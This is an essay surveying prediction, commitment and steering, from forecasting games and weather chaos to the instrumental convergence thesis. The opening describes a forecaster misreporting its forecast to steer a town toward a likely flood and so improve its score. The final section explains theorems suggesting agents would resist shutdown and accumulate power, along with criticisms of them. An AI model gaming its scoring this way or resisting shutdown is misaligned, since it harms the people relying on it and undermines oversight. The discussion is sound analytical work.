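Forecasters can also steer people who ask only for conditional predictions. Suppose an adviser tells the town how likely each plan is to keep it dry, and the town adopts the plan with the better chance. Raising the levee would work with probability 0.6, and buying pumps with probability 0.05. If the adviser is honest, the town raises the levee, and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.24. But if the adviser claims that the levee has only a 1 per cent chance, the town buys the pumps. The adviser's forecast for the pumps is accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.0475, and nobody tests its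 claim about the levee. The adviser has improved its expected score by raising the chance of a flood from 40 to 95 per cent.

According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this approach can't be relied on to find the best action. A year later, other researchers showed that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts by giving every option some chance of being chosen at random, though the town would then occasionally have to buy the pumps. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters, in which one gains what another loses. Steering the town towards a predictable flood would make forecasting easier for all of them, so none would gain an advantage.

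## A predictor facing an opponent who commits first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each decides whether to swerve. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, and would least like to crash. Suppose that one of them is a predictor that always foresees the other's move. These are the payoffs, with the predictor's first:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
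|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The predictor's best reply is always the opposite of the move it foresees. If the opponent will swerve, the predictor drives straight and the opponent gets 2. If the opponent will drive straight, the predictor swerves, because swerving earns it 2 and driving straight would earn it 1. An opponent who knows this can work out that swerving will earn him 2 and driving straight will earn him 4. So he drives straight, and the predictor, foreseeing this, swerves.

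Nobody hears this forecast, and it is accurate. The predictor still gets its second-worst outcome, because the opponent knows that it can foresee him. If neither driver had any foresight, each could reasonably swerve half the time, since both moves would then be worth 2.5 on average. (There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always swerves and the other never does, but nothing about the game favours one over the other.) Taking the even case as the starting point, we can compare foresight that the opponent knows about with foresight that he doesn't:

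| What the predictor has | What the opponent does | Predictor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight | Swerves half the time | 2.5 |
| Secret foresight | Swerves half the time | 3 |
| Foresight the opponent knows about | Always drives straight | 2 |

### Brams's paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the "paradox of omniscience". In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), he used game theory to study how a being such as God would fare in games against an ordinary person. Chapter 4 gives the conditions for the paradox: the being is omniscient and the person knows it, neither player has a dominant strategy (a move that is better whatever the other player does), and the resulting outcome is the best one for the person but not for the being. Dominant strategies are excluded because a being that had one would follow it whatever it foresaw,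 so its foresight wouldn't explain the result. Of the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties, the paradox arises in six, including Chicken.

In two further games, the person gets only his second-best outcome, and the players miss another outcome that both would prefer. A game of this kind looks like this, with the being's payoffs first:

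| | Person trusts | Person doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Being keeps faith | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Being cheats | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

If the person trusts the being, the being foresees this and cheats, leaving him with 1. So he doesn't trust it, and they end up with 2 and 3. They can't reach 3 and 4 if the being always makes its best reply to what it foresees and the person knows this.

Brams thought the predictor could often escape this disadvantage if the game continued after the first moves. In his theory of moves, the players choose starting positions and can then take turns changing them. Suppose the opponent in Chicken starts by driving straight and the predictor starts by swerving. The predictor can switch to driving straight, putting them on course to crash. The opponent then does better to swerve, which gives the predictor a payoff of 4. Driving straight is therefore no longer a safe opening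 for the opponent.

This result depends heavily on the rules about turns. Once both cars are heading for a crash, each driver wants the other to give way, and the opponent does so only because it is his turn. He can't give way if he has thrown his steering wheel out of the window. Brams also identified six games with a second paradox of omniscience, which further moves may not resolve.

In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once. That seems right, since letting the players take turns makes it a different game. Jordan adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can be a strategic liability.

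### The predictor doesn't have to be perfect

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* and the payoffs are amounts of money, so we can average them. The opponent can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from driving straight and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from swerving, so driving straight is better whenever *p* is above 0.5. If a crash cost him 10 instead of earning him 1, driving straight would be better only when *p* was above about 0.87. In both cases, the more accurate the predictor is, the safer it is for the opponent to force it to swerve.

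*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The machine can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how the machine works but has heard that it is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1.

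One commenter pointed out that even a rock resting on the accelerator can win at Chicken. Another objected that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose. But a man who has thrown away his steering wheel has plenty to lose, and he does as well as the rock. Like the rock, he cannot respond to the other driver.

### When foresight helps

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The predictor wins if the sides match, and the opponent wins if they don't. A predictor that foresees the opponent's choice copies it and wins every round, so committing first doesn't help the opponent. His only defence is to randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee, for example by tossing a coin after the predictor has chosen. He then wins half the time. A computer's random-number routine wouldn't protect him if the predictor could run it too.

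Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other and learn their move. They prove that only the simulator benefits in zero-sum games such as matching pennies. But they also give a game in which only the simulated player benefits. The simulator's payoffs come first:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
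|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the opponent plays left, which is better for him whatever the simulator does. The simulator plays down and gets 2. If he knows that she will simulate him, he plays right. Her best reply is up, which gives her 1 and him 2. She would prefer to be unable to simulate him, but he may not believe her if she promises not to. Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone pays her even a little to simulate, she always does, and the game becomes one in which her opponent commits first.

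Simulation can also benefit both players. In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could have it steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while the company cheats only 7 per cent of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Her foresight helps here because the only obstacle was that she couldn't trust the company.

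### Two prescient players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Peden gives a version in which Paul Atreides from *Dune* meets the equally prescient Thallo once, and each must cooperate or fight. Paul likes ruling alone best, followed by joint rule, galactic war and Thallo ruling alone. Thallo has the same preferences with the roles reversed. We can score each player's outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

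If Paul foresees that Thallo will cooperate, fighting gets him 4 instead of 3. If he foresees that Thallo will fight, fighting gets him 2 instead of 1. The same is true for Thallo, so they go to war and get 2 each, although joint rule would have given them 3 each.

Fighting is a dominant strategy, so two people with no foresight would also face this trap if they met only once. Peden, however, presents the trap as one that foresight creates and that ordinary people might escape.

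His argument works better for repeated meetings. Suppose Paul and Thallo foresee that they will meet exactly ten times. They have no reason to cooperate at the tenth meeting, because neither can punish the other afterwards. They both know this, so cooperating at the ninth can't earn them cooperation at the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting. They fight every time and score 20 each, when they could have scored 30 by cooperating.

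Players who don't know when their meetings will end can do better with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. With these scores, neither player can gain by abandoning tit-for-tat if there is always at least an even chance of another meeting. The harm here comes from foreseeing the end, which ordinary people can also do under a fixed-term contract.

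### Choosing a policy before predicting

The predictor in Chicken lost because it waited to see what the opponent would do and then took its best reply. It could instead commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance how it will respond to each move it might foresee. There are four policies. If the opponent knows which one the predictor has adopted before he chooses, the results are as follows:

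| Predictor's policy | Opponent gets by swerving | Opponent gets by driving straight | Predictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of what he does | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Always swerve | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Do the same as he does | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Always drive straight | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The predictor can drive straight throughout, so its option set never shrinks. But once it foresees that the opponent will drive straight, its choice set contains only swerving, because it always takes the best reply to what it foresees. An agent that can ignore its forecast and drive straight, or that uses its forecast to copy the opponent, isn't bound in this way. Either agent must be willing to crash if the opponent drives straight anyway, and the opponent must believe that it is.

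Copying also works in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent without foresight. Suppose Paul's policy is to do whatever he foresees Thallo doing, and Thallo knows this. Thallo gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by fighting, so he cooperates. Paul then has to cooperate too, even though fighting would get him 4.

Some decision theorists think a rational agent wouldn't need to bind itself to such a policy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a traveller who needs a lift to town and promises to pay on arrival, though nobody can make him pay. The driver can predict whether he will keep the promise. A traveller who considers only what his actions cause sees no reason to pay once he is in town, so the driver leaves him behind. Under functional decision theory, he chooses as if his choice also determined what an accurate predictor expects of him. He pays because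 that is how he gets the lift, and the paper calls this "costless commitment".

A tough policy works only if the other party can predict that the agent will follow it. In Slepnev's game, the human didn't know how the machine worked, so a tougher policy couldn't have influenced him. If the machine had always written 9, both would have received nothing. The machine followed updateless decision theory, which tells agents to choose policies rather than individual actions, but it still wrote 1. Once the machine has worked out what the human will do, its choice of policy can't change his mind.

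A predictor can also choose a policy that is too greedy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a game in which one player sees her opponent's move before replying, and he can pay to simulate her policy before he moves. She can steer him towards one move by threatening the harshest possible reply to all the others, then reduce his payoff from that move to what he could have guaranteed himself anyway. But he then has no reason to pay for the simulation, and any cooperation that depended on it fails.

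### The race to commit

If the opponent can choose a policy too, choosing policies becomes another game of Chicken, played before the original one. Both players may want to commit to always driving straight, but they crash if both do, and if only one does, the other has to swerve.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race. He describes agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when threats will work and give in to credible threats from others. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do, though not necessarily earlier in clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns about another agent's commitment while still choosing its own, so thinking carefully about the other side can make it lose.

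An agent that commits early does so when it knows little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, then meet and discover that they used different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. Suppose they have 100 units to divide. One will fight anyone who demands more than 50, and the other thinks its fair share is 60 and will fight anyone who withholds it. They go to war because each thinks it is standing up to a bully.

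One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this danger. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh it against the advantage of committing first, and might commit before they were wise enough to do it well. People rarely get into such fights, but they also find it hard to make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system might make one by editing its own code. He isn't certain that this is a big problem.

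*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed making your own commitment before simulating the other side, so that nothing the other side does can influence you. Within days, its author announced a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that resisting influence is easy, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Ignorance alone can't prevent the conflict, since two drivers who commit without looking can still crash.

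### Commitments that depend on each other

Agents could also make their commitments conditional. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does, cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium. To make such commitments, the players may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

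Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that read each other's code can cooperate fully even if they meet only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that his early constructions are brittle because they require the two programs' code to match exactly. Andrew Critch later used a version of Löb's theorem to extend such results to agents with limited computing power. Two programs that simply simulate each other may never finish, like the program that tried to run a copy of itself. The 2025 paper also reports that language models both cooperated and deceived when researchers had them play games in which they could read each other's code.

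Even with these methods, the players still have to choose which agreement to make. In Chicken, they might agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. Game theory's many "folk theorems" show that, with suitable commitments, players can reach almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. That leaves a great many outcomes for them to disagree about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of selecting among equilibria "unsolved and arguably unsolvable".

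### Making a clash less costly

Some researchers leave that problem alone and try to make failure less harmful. Suppose a saboteur threatens to breach the levee unless the town pays him. The planner could adopt a *surrogate goal* by coming to care as much about protecting a worthless scarecrow as about protecting the levee. The saboteur can then get as much by threatening the scarecrow, and if the planner refuses to pay, the town loses only the scarecrow. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the next year.

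*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't harm the other side, unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, and that nobody has to judge who is in the stronger position. But the saboteur must believe that the planner would pay to save the scarecrow. He may also ignore the scarecrow and threaten the levee as before.

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off however they would have played it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs one for a version of Chicken with a much worse crash. The second driver has a third move, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never normally concede, because swerving is always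 better.

Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips decide what they do:

| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons for choosing each move as before. If they therefore choose as they would have originally, neither can lose by accepting the slips, even if they disagree about who would have won.

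Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can also pay, or be paid by, an outside party depending on the result, such improvements exist in essentially every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total. This excludes matching pennies, where any gain for one player is a loss for the other. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements substantially larger and more common than earlier methods had.

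With the slips, the predictor's choice still depends on its opponent's. If it is the first driver and foresees that the second will write "dare", it will still write "swerve", but it will get 3 instead of 1. The drivers also have to agree to use the slips while they can still do what the slips require, since a driver who has already thrown away the steering wheel can't swerve.

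## A planner facing the weather

The levee planner wants to know when the river will next flood, which depends on the weather. Most of the earlier cases assumed that the agent had foresight. If no physical agent can predict far enough ahead, the worry that foresight removes its choices may never arise.

The obstacle to predicting the weather is chaos. Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two states that look identical today can lead to completely different weather later. The logical obstacle that defeats a forecaster facing a contrary machine doesn't apply here, because clouds don't react to forecasts.

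### What better measurement buys

Suppose the planner's picture of the atmosphere is wrong by a small amount *e*. After a time *t*, the error has grown to about *e* × exp(*kt*), where *k* measures how fast errors grow. The forecast is useful until the error reaches *E*, the largest error the planner can tolerate. Solving *e* × exp(*kt*) = *E* gives the forecast horizon:

*t* = ln(*E*/*e*) / *k*

If errors double every day, *k* is about 0.69 per day. For a planner that can tolerate an error of 5 degrees, the horizon is as follows:

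| Starting error (degrees) | Forecast horizon (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 15.6 |
| 0.0000001 | 25.6 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same ten days. Heninger and Johnson describe this as only logarithmic returns from reducing the initial uncertainty. A faster computer doesn't help once the calculation is accurate enough, because the remaining error comes from the data.

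Outside influences also limit the forecast. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence couldn't find out, repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about perfectly hard billiard balls. The gravity of people standing near the table can make the balls' paths uncertain after six or seven collisions. To predict more collisions, a superintelligence would have to track the people as well as the balls.

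### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out such a limit for a simplified game. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm.

Suppose the ball hits the disk a tiny distance, *d* centimetres, to one side of where the player aimed. The disk is curved, so its surface there is tilted at least *d*/2 radians more or less than at the intended point. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at least *d* radians off course. By the time it has travelled 5 cm to the next disk, it is at least 5*d* centimetres from its intended path, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

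An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may miss the next disk. No player could avoid this by launching the ball more precisely, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing its position more exactly would make its velocity less certain. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better equipment might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than we can, but it couldn't predict more than 12 bounces.

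AI Impacts, the research group that published this work, concludes more broadly that because many skills require conditional prediction, no mind can become very skilled at them where chaos makes such predictions unreliable.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the board. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics argued that this undermines his conclusion. One imagined an agent choosing between an action that leads to total chaos and one that earns the highest possible reward. The agent can do perfectly without knowing anything about the chaos. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly suggested asking a superintelligence for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

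The critics are right that Heninger goes too far in saying nobody can plan to perform consistently well without predicting what will happen. But their reply works only where there is a safe ramp. If the town has to hold an outdoor ceremony on a particular day next year, no plan can guarantee sunshine.

### Planning for a flood without a date

A levee is more like the ramp. Suppose the river has a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. The planner can't say which year it will flood, but the chance of at least one flood in the next 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The planner can use that figure to compare the levee, the new houses and the pumps. Chaos may therefore still leave it with only one plan worth choosing.

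The 1 per cent figure may itself be unreliable. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably. The planner might then prefer a plan that works tolerably well for many ways the river might behave. Unlike a planner with perfect foresight, it would also have a reason to keep its options open, for example by leaving room to raise the levee again.

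### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

A team led by Fuqing Zhang reached a similar figure with far more detailed models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). According to Penn State's *Predictability limit*, daily mid-latitude forecasts were then reliable for nine or ten days, and better technology might add four or five more. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends an estimate of at most five extra days, even with a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth of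 their current size. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors stopped growing only after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

The formula for the horizon may even overestimate how far ahead a planner could see, because it implies that precise enough measurements would let it see as far as it liked. In the atmosphere, very small errors seem to grow faster than larger ones, because they begin in small, fast-changing features such as individual clouds. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Then no number of improvements could add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth of errors.

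### What the AI weather models suggest

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two recent AI models, learned to forecast from about 40 years of reconstructed weather records. Such models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to look for better starting conditions. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. On average, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

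Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting states, so these weren't real forecasts. They claim only that such states exist and that nobody yet knows how to identify them in time. The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's mistakes rather than errors in the weather records. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

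Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports that suspicion. Adjusting GraphCast itself improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. Many of the earlier "better" starting states had apparently been compensating for faults in GraphCast.

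Researchers also disagree about whether these models represent chaos correctly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, because small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly and the atmosphere may be more predictable than meteorologists thought.

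Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*: the training data leave out the small, fast features where errors grow quickest. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model that saw only the slow variables forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. A model trained on all the variables reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

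The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of small features on large ones without picking up the small features' fast-growing errors.

This experiment makes it risky to infer how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted from a model that doesn't contain its fastest-growing errors. It also suggests that a good forecaster may do better by ignoring some details than by tracking them all, as Laplace's intelligence would. Even a horizon of 33 days would be very short for a planner whose levee has to last 50 years.

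### Data that a predictor can't collect

A predictor might be unable to gather the data it needs, however long it tries. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) bases this argument on the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, under which no physical procedure can exactly copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the original doesn't get around this, because the measurement reveals only part of the information and destroys the rest.

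Aaronson is interested in events to which nobody could reliably assign even a probability. He calls this uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks that people can measure. Ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough for his purposes. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities exactly.

Aaronson suggests that some quantum states may have survived from the early universe without passing through anything that a predictor could have measured without disturbing it. He calls these hypothetical states "freebits". If a freebit affected whether a neuron fired, chaos in the brain might amplify the effect until it changed a decision. A predictor that tried to learn the freebit's state in advance would disturb it.

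He doesn't claim this is true. It depends on whether such states exist and whether the brain is sensitive to them, and he regards both as open scientific questions. Scanning robots might be able to record everything relevant to a person's thinking without reaching the scale at which the theorem matters.

Aaronson doesn't think his argument applies to the weather. A supercomputer that measured the atmosphere as precisely as quantum physics allows might give a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. So the levee planner could still have good probabilities for floods.

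The argument doesn't show that an ordinary computer program is unpredictable either, since anyone with access to its memory can copy the program. Aaronson considers a program that breaks ties by watching a gerbil run around in a box. If the gerbil's movements depended on freebits, nobody could predict the program completely, but it seems absurd to say that the gerbil makes the program free. He calls this the most serious objection to his picture. He answers that the gerbil is easy to disconnect from the program, while the source of unpredictability in a brain may be inseparable from its thinking. Even so, he treats unpredictability as at most a necessary condition for free will.

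Heninger and Johnson hope that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. One commenter replied that people already manipulate each other successfully without superintelligence. Both could be right, since an advertiser doesn't need to predict what any particular customer will do on a given day.

AI systems have also begun to compete with people at forecasting elections, prices and other world events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On its ForecastBench test, where lower scores are better and answering "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the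 same rate, though it thought this could happen a year earlier or later. A planner that forecast as well as the best humans would still be uncertain about most of what matters to it.

### Steering with small pushes

But chaos also means that small causes have large effects, so an agent that can compute those effects can bring about large changes with very little effort. If differences double every day, a push today needs to be only about a thousandth the size of the change it will produce in ten days.

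This doesn't contradict Aaronson's claim that a butterfly hardly affects the chance of a storm, because he was describing a butterfly that flaps at random, which is as likely to prevent the storm as to cause it. A planner would choose a flap that prevents it. To do that, it needs a forecast accurate enough to distinguish that flap from one that causes a storm ten days later. As one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay put it, an agent can't control a system beyond its ability to predict it.

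That is true of a single push, but a planner that can keep intervening needs much less foresight. Suppose a system's distance from its target doubles every day, and the planner can measure that distance to within 0.01. If it only watches, its forecast may be wrong by more than 1 within a week. If it instead measures the distance every morning and pushes the system, aiming to bring it back to the target by the next morning, the system will miss only by the measurement error, which will have doubled to at most 0.02. After the first day, the system never strays further than that, and no push has to be larger than 0.06. The planner can continue for years without being able to forecast more than a week ahead. If it stops, the system may be more than 1 away within six days.

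The longest reply to Heninger on LessWrong illustrates this point with fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems hold extremely chaotic plasma in place. The commenter argues that speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. Another commenter adds that control becomes much harder when other agents push back, since they can cancel a small disturbance before it grows.

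A planner that learns which small pushes have large effects can reliably bring about futures that it couldn't before. It may still find one of these new futures better than all the others.

### Experiments on a toy atmosphere

In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested this kind of steering on a three-variable model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The model's state follows one of two loops, which together look like a butterfly's wings, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the state on one loop.

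One run of the model stood in for nature. A controller received only noisy observations of this run, from which it made several slightly different forecasts. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that didn't, used the difference to choose a small push, and applied that push to the run standing in for nature. This kept the system on the chosen wing. With longer forecasts, the controller could succeed using pushes smaller than 3 per cent of the typical error in its observations.

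In 2023, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard applied the method to a larger Lorenz model, with 40 variables arranged in a ring like places along a line of latitude. They tried to reduce the number of extreme events over simulated periods of 100 years. They also studied how the results varied with the length of the controller's forecasts, the size of its pushes, where it could apply them, and the quality of its observations.

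Controlling the real atmosphere would be much harder. In these experiments, the controller's forecasts used the same equations as "nature", and it could change nature's variables directly. A real planner would need machines that could heat or move the right air at the right time, and its model would have millions of variables and be imperfect. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to calculate small adjustments to the starting weather, and these worked far better in GraphCast than in another model, Pangu-Weather. Similarly, an intervention that prevents a flood in the planner's model might do little to prevent the real flood.

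## A single planner that steers the long-run future

A planner that wanted to steer a whole civilisation could measure and correct as it went, as a controller does to keep a chaotic system on target, so it would not have to foresee the world a thousand years from now. Its actions would affect everyone else's alternatives as well as its own.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on what drives history, argues that nobody has steered on this scale before. Ten billion years ago, physics best explained what was happening in the universe. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and by ten thousand years ago the spread of ideas and customs had become important too. Each process led to the next without foresight. Even when people were involved, they often didn't understand what they were taking part in, as when they made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

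People can look ahead and are good at steering on small and medium scales, as when they plan a building or a vaccination campaign. But they can't choose the long-run course of the world, because they understand it poorly, most of them care more about the near future, and they find it hard to coordinate. As a result, arms races, markets and old institutions produce large effects that nobody chose. For example, factory farming, which many people find repugnant, grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat.

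According to the essay, this would change if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition could foresee and shape new forces, cared about the distant future, and could coordinate well enough to act on its plans. AI might help with the foresight and coordination. The agent or coalition could then allow only the new forces it approved of, so the change would probably be permanent. The essay considers such a transition very likely at some point, but allows that the world might grow more complicated faster than anyone's foresight improves.

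If this is right, prediction gives humanity more futures to choose from. Humanity today can't reliably bring about a world without arms races, much as someone who doesn't know the combination can't open a safe. Better foresight and coordination would make that world one humanity could choose. The steering wouldn't have to be all-powerful or controlled by one person. *The Choice Transition* counts a liberal democracy with well-informed voters as one possible result.

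The future might still follow a single path if every planner had reason to take the same steps, if planners who took different steps lost out to competitors, or if one planner made a choice that everyone later had to follow.

### The same first step for different goals

In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

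A small decision tree shows the idea. A machine must take one of three first steps, which lead to six possible endings. It cares only about the ending, and it ranks all six from best to worst without ties. There are 720 possible rankings:

| First step | Endings it can lead to | Rankings that favour this step |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | The machine stays off | 120 |
| Spend the budget on pumps | Dry basements | 120 |
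| Gather money and land | A higher levee, a new town, a hospital or a telescope | 480 |

Gathering money and land is the best first step whenever one of the four endings it leads to comes top, which happens in 480 rankings, or two thirds of the total. Every ending, including the one in which the machine stays off, comes top in exactly 120 rankings, so those 480 divide equally between the levee, the town, the hospital and the telescope. Rankings that share a best first step can therefore favour different endings. In this tree, so many rankings share the step because it leads to so many endings.

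Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. In their model, an agent receives a reward in every state it visits, and later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

*Power(s)* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (*V(s)* − *R(s)*)

Here *V(s)* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R(s)* is the reward for *s* itself, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The average covers all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose that each ending in the tree is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 per step. A machine that has shut down has a power of 0.5, because it has only one ending. A machine that has gathered resources has a power of about 0.94,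 because there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of its four endings is worth 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that if state A offers a copy of everything state B offers, then A gives the agent more power than B under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states as B gives more than A. They also proved that, for regions the agent can't reach by any other route, moving towards the larger set of options is optimal under at least as many shuffles as moving towards the smaller one. They concluded that such agents would tend to avoid being shut down, since an agent that has been shut down usually can't reach any other state. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

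### From useful power to dangerous power

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. He doubts this means that many agents would seek power, and he doubts even more that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In the theorems, "power" only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might include saving the whales.

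The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Thorstad reports that Gallow thinks disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

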